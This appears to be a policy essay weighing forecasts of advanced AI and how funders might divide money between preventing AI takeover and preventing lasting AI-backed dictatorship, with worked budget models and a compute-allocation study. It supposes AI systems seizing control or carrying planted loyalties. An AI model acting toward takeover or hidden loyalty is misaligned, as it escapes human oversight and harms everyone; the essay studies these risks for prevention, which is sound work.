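Predictions about timing have changed a great deal since those surveys, and they are just as sensitive to wording. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how people understood the questions.

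In November 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

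The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts differ by less than their dates suggest, because the 2027 forecast is for replacing AI researchers and the 2040 forecast is for automating everything. AI could design better AI for years before robots could do every plumber's job. The forecasters still disagree widely on the more comparable question of AI outperforming experts. Erdil's 20% estimate is lower than the AI Futures Project's lowest figure, even though it allows an extra year.

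Neither forecast gives the probability of harm. That depends partly on whether an AI that outperforms every expert is loyal to everyone, to one general or to nobody, and a forecaster could predict the date correctly but be mistaken about the AI's loyalty.

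## A worked example of dividing a research budget

A small model can show which disagreements would change how a funder should divide a budget, and by how much. The inputs below are illustrative, but the 10% chance of takeover matches one of the median answers in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers.

### The model

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover, which would destroy everything the funder cares about. If there is no takeover, there is a 20% chance of lasting harm from obedient AI, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove, which would destroy half of what the funder cares about. Suppose also that each time the world doubles its spending on preventing one of these dangers, the chance of that danger falls by 5% of its current value. Doubling the spending on takeover would then cut its chance from 10% to 9.5%, and doubling it on lasting harm would cut that chance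 from 20% to 19%.

Preventing a takeover saves 90% of the future's value on average, because the world that survives still has a 20% chance of losing half its value. Cutting the chance of takeover by half a percentage point is therefore worth 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 of the future's value. Preventing lasting harm matters only if there is no takeover, which is 90% likely, so cutting the chance of lasting harm by one percentage point is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is also 0.0045. Doubling either budget does the same amount of good, so the two budgets should be equal.

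In symbols, *p* is the chance of takeover, *q* is the chance of lasting harm if there is no takeover, and *V* is the cost of that harm when a takeover costs 1. The best ratio of total spending on takeover to total spending on lasting harm is

*p*(1 − *qV*) to (1 − *p*)*qV*

With the starting inputs, this ratio is 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.1, or 1 to 1. The 5% cancels out because it is the same for both dangers. The formula holds *p* and *q* at their starting values, which is accurate enough if research removes only a small part of each risk.

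The ratio applies to everyone's combined spending, not to one funder's new money. Suppose the world already spends $80 million on takeover and $20 million on lasting harm. (A 4 to 1 split is within the range that different ways of counting gave for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest grants.) One more dollar would increase the $20 million by four times the percentage it would increase the $80 million, so it does four times as much good when spent on lasting harm.

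A funder with $60 million to add should therefore give all of it to work on lasting harm, which would make the two budgets equal. Splitting the money evenly would do about 89% as much good, and giving it all to takeover research, which already has the larger budget, would do about 40% as much.

### Changing one input at a time

Someone who expects even the worst dictatorship to collapse within a few generations might set *V* at 0.1. Lasting harm then threatens 2% of the surviving world's value, and the best ratio is 0.098 to 0.018, or about 5.4 to 1 in favor of work on takeover. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as a takeover would set *V* at 1 and favor work on lasting harm by 2.25 to 1.

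The two kinds of work may also affect each other. If doubling the spending on lasting harm cuts *q* by 5%, it might also cut *p* by a quarter as much, or 1.25%, perhaps because audits for planted loyalties sometimes find accidental goals too. This raises the value of the work from 0.09 to 0.1125, and the ratio becomes 0.8 to 1.

Alignment work could have the opposite effect if it gives a dictator more reliable AI. If it raises *q* by half as large a share as it cuts *p*, the extra harm cancels half its benefit, and the ratio becomes 1 to 2. If it raised *q* by the same share as it cut *p*, it would do no good on balance.

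| Change to the starting inputs | Best ratio, takeover to lasting harm | Takeover's share of all spending | Where the next dollar does more good if spending is now 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | Lasting harm, by 4 times |
| Lasting harm costs 0.1 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% | Takeover, by 1.4 times |
| Lasting harm costs 1 | 1 to 2.25 | 31% | Lasting harm, by 9 times |
| Takeover has a 20% chance | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | Lasting harm, by 1.8 times |
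| Lasting harm is half as tractable | 2 to 1 | 67% | Lasting harm, by 2 times |
| Work on lasting harm also cuts the chance of takeover | 0.8 to 1 | 44% | Lasting harm, by 5 times |
| Alignment work makes lasting harm more likely | 1 to 2 | 33% | Lasting harm, by 8 times |

The next dollar should go to lasting harm in every row except one, even where takeover deserves most of the total. But if the loss from lasting harm is 0.1 and lasting harm is also half as tractable, the best ratio is almost 11 to 1 in favor of takeover, and the next dollar does nearly three times as much good there.

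Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a very similar model, which multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the average value of the future if we do. In one of its examples, the chance of survival is 80% and the average value is 10% of that of the best feasible future. In the formula above, *p* is then 0.2 and *qV* is 0.9, so the best ratio is 1 to 36 in favor of improving the future.

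Forethought also guesses that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than increasing the chance of survival. Including this would put the ratio between 1 to 3.6 and 2.8 to 1, so which kind of work should get more depends on the guess about tractability. The 90% loss also includes much more than harm from obedient AI, such as bad decisions about who owns resources in space, so not all of it counts in favor of research on coups.

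### When one danger changes the value of preventing the other

The model treats the two dangers as independent, but a world that nearly suffers a takeover is probably badly run in other ways. In another of Forethought's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they did so in the badly run world. The future they saved is therefore worth only 1.9% on average, compared with the 10% estimated by ignoring the link between risk and value.

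This correlation also makes preventing lasting harm less valuable, because a badly run world is more likely to suffer a takeover anyway. The reduction is the same size for both dangers, so the best ratio is still 1 to 1 with the starting inputs above. In Forethought's example, the reduction removes a much larger share of the value of survival work, because so little of the future's value depended on survival in the first place.

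Economists have found cases where a second danger makes it more valuable to prevent the first. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that would each halve what people can consume. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert one if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other were also coming, because people who expect to be poor have more need of what they can save. The second figure is higher only if people are sufficiently averse to risk. Averting both disasters is worth 60%, which is less than twice the 40% for averting one. If each costs 35% to avert, society should avert exactly one, even though either would be worth averting by itself.

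The model's discount on preventing takeover makes sense if a takeover would end everything of value, just as saving someone from drowning adds fewer years to their life if they have a fatal disease. Martin and Pindyck's result applies instead to disasters that leave people alive but poorer, such as a cyberattack that damages the economy, because saving someone's last $1,000 matters more if they have just lost another $1,000.

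### Do returns really fall this way?

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why each doubling of spending might do the same amount of good. Imagine a field with ten questions that cost about $1 million each to answer, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. The first $10 million answers ten questions, the next $100 million answers ten more, and the last ten cost $1 billion. If the hard questions are no more valuable than the easy ones, total spending has to grow about tenfold each time to achieve the same additional benefit.

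Dickens applied a similar rule to work on how AI will treat animals. He put the chance that an AI aligned with humans would be bad for animals at perhaps 20%, and noted that this work gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. He concluded that the next dollar spent on this work probably does more good than the next dollar spent on AI safety.

The rule is least reliable when a field is just beginning or nearly finished, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Research on gradual disempowerment is near its beginning, and alignment might depend on a single discovery, so both fields could be exceptions. Even in a suitable field, returns may fall more slowly than the rule implies. In an example by Cotton-Barratt, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. Under the rule, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 should have halved the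 value of the next unit, but the value fell only by a factor of about 1.4.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a more general rule, in which the value of the next dollar falls as spending rises, at a rate set by a number called η (eta). The doubling rule is the case where η is 1. Coefficient Giving has said it uses 1 by default, but it used 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities.

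If η were 0.375 for AI research, the imbalance of 4 to 1 would matter much less: with the starting inputs, the next dollar would do about 1.7 times as much good on lasting harm as on takeover, instead of four times. But differences between the dangers would matter more, because a funder would have to spend a great deal on the better option before its advantage disappeared. If takeover work were 5.4 times as valuable at equal spending, the best ratio would rise from 5.4 to 1 to about 90 to 1. A funder who disagrees with the doubling rule can therefore divide the budget very differently while holding the same beliefs about risk.

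Returns might even increase at first. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in charity than in business. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* describes a framework in which an organization becomes more efficient as it grows, up to some threshold. If three researchers need a fourth who understands military law before they can finish anything, funding the fourth could do more good than funding the first three did. A donor with $300,000 might then do more good by completing one team than by starting three.

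### When skilled people are scarcer than money

The model divides dollars, which may not be a funder's scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving describes people rather than funding as the biggest constraint on its work against global catastrophes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do that job.

A funder in this position should divide its staff's time instead. Suppose it has ten grantmakers. In a year, each can grant $15 million to established alignment groups or $3 million to the small, new groups that study coups. If the two dangers deserve equal attention and the doubling rule holds, the funder should assign five people to each. The two teams would give $75 million to alignment and $15 million to work on coups. The funder would have divided its scarcest resource, staff time, evenly, though an outsider who saw the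 5 to 1 spending ratio might think it cared much more about takeover.

A funder that wants to spend more on research into coups may therefore have to start by hiring someone who knows the subject. It could instead pay for training, so that there are more good applicants in two or three years.

### Timing

Whether to spend for the next two years or the next twenty is a separate decision. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that preventing a takeover is worth more if the surviving world is likely to be a good one, which also depends on the date. This is a reply to the common argument that safety work matters most if the date is early, because the risk of takeover is then higher and fewer people will have had time to work on it.

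William MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimated how good that world would be, as a fraction of the best achievable value. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but were also highest for 2035. They worried most about a few people seizing extreme power if the date was early, and about the influence of authoritarian governments such as China's if it was late.

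By these figures, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario. A researcher who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders are less likely to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. For work on improving the world that follows if people avoid a takeover, Forethought tentatively favors dates more than ten years away, when people are more likely to have avoided one.

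MacAskill and Taylor say that if they had made their estimates on a different day, the earliest date could have come out best. They also set aside how likely each date is, which a funder can't do. Someone who gives the 2027 scenario a 70% chance and the 2035 scenario a 20% chance thinks 2027 is 3.5 times as likely. That outweighs a 50% difference in value, unless money is much harder to use well in the short time left. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 therefore strengthens the case for preparing for an early date.

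It is less clear that an early date favors takeover over lasting harm. The estimated chance of extreme power concentration, if there is no takeover, is 20–24% for 2027 and about 14–20% for 2035. If a shorter timeline doubled both chances in the model, to 20% for takeover and 40% for lasting harm, the best ratio would still be 1 to 1.

A comment on *Broad timelines* argues that work designed for short timelines is usually still useful if timelines are long, and that work designed for long timelines is less often useful if they are short. An audit for hidden loyalties that is ready in 2027 can still find them in 2035. But a funder that spends its whole budget by 2027 will have nothing left for problems discovered later.

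### When there is no common unit of cost

Choosing a value for *V* means comparing a human dictatorship with an AI takeover on a single scale, and some people think no such scale exists. Loi and colleagues' argument about basic rights, for example, is incompatible with one. Even Dickens, who believes in calculating cost-effectiveness, left AI-backed coups out of his detailed review partly because he found their importance hard to weigh.

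Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* offers a way to divide money without converting all results into a single measure. A worldview here is a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Coefficient supports four, which emphasize global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals, and it divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall.

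One objection is that spreading the money wastes some of it, because one worldview may be far better than the others. An investor spreads money around to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist whose project fails doesn't go bankrupt. Coefficient Giving accepts this point about risk, but replies that more evidence can't settle disagreements about values. It also gives a reason that doesn't depend on moral philosophy, which is that each worldview has a limited number of excellent projects, so a very large funder that backed only one worldview would end up paying for mediocre projects. Smaller donors have less reason to spread their money, and Coefficient says it can make sense for them to concentrate on one area.

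In the model, splitting the money between worldviews gives a different answer from averaging their costs. Suppose a funder finds two views equally credible, one on which lasting harm costs 0.1 and another on which it costs 1. If the two costs are on the same scale, the funder can use their average, 0.55, and the formula gives takeover 47% of the total. If they are not, the funder can divide half the money according to each view. Takeover would then get 84% of the first view's half and 31% of the second's, or 58% of the total.

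This method requires the funder to judge credibility instead of cost, which is also hard to do. The result also depends on how the funder defines the worldviews, since splitting one view into two similar ones could bring it more money. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula. Both takeover and a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would fall under its worldview about catastrophic risks, so its staff still have to compare them.

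### Donors who react to each other

Donors who look only at what others have already given can together overcorrect an imbalance. Suppose ten donors have $10 million each, and the world spends $80 million on takeover research and $20 million on research into lasting harm. Each donor correctly calculates that the next dollar would do four times as much good on lasting harm. If they all give there, the totals become $80 million and $120 million, although the best split in the model is $100 million each. If they published their plans in advance, the last two donors could give to takeover research instead.

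Donors can also displace each other. If one gives $10 million to research on coups, a larger foundation that had planned to fund that research may move its own $10 million to alignment. The first donor has then in effect paid for alignment. This is less likely when the larger foundation doesn't value the research enough to fund it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* therefore suggests that donors should look for causes that matter more by their own values than by other donors', and not simply for causes with little funding.

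### Making the budget larger

The example so far takes the total budget as given, but some economists think it should be far larger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2025 estimate by Jones that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. For the United States alone, that would be about $300 billion a year, roughly 160 times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even on Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

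AI companies could enlarge the safety budget by moving computing power from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that computing power should come from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay the company's next models. Taking it from capability research delays those models, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one but exposes people to the dangers of existing models for longer.

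Gan models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In the model, going from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Most of these figures are assumptions, some of them from the AI Futures Project.

A regulator then lets the company cut the value of its services to customers by 11.5% over those months. If the company uses the freed computing power to raise safety's share to a steady 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 58%. If it instead gives safety more than a third at the start and less later, the chance falls to about 51%, because early discoveries protect people for longer.

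Who should give up the computing power depends on how much customers could use after the 18 months, when capability research no longer needs its share. If they could use more than about 63.5% of all the company's computing power, they would lose a lot from a delay, so it is better to take the extra safety computing from customers during the 18 months. If they could use less, capability research should also contribute. Once customers have already given up a lot, slowing capability research becomes the better option, however much they could use later.

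The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing power, because taking a little from such a large share causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that the company should slow capability research rather than ration its customers further. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62%, just below the threshold.

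Gan's model includes only one catastrophe, loss of control, and only one company, with a 12-month limit on delays to represent competition from rivals. It therefore omits a possible benefit of slowing capability research, which is more time for work on courts, elections and the command of armies. That work needs few chips but a lot of time, which cutting customers' service would not provide.
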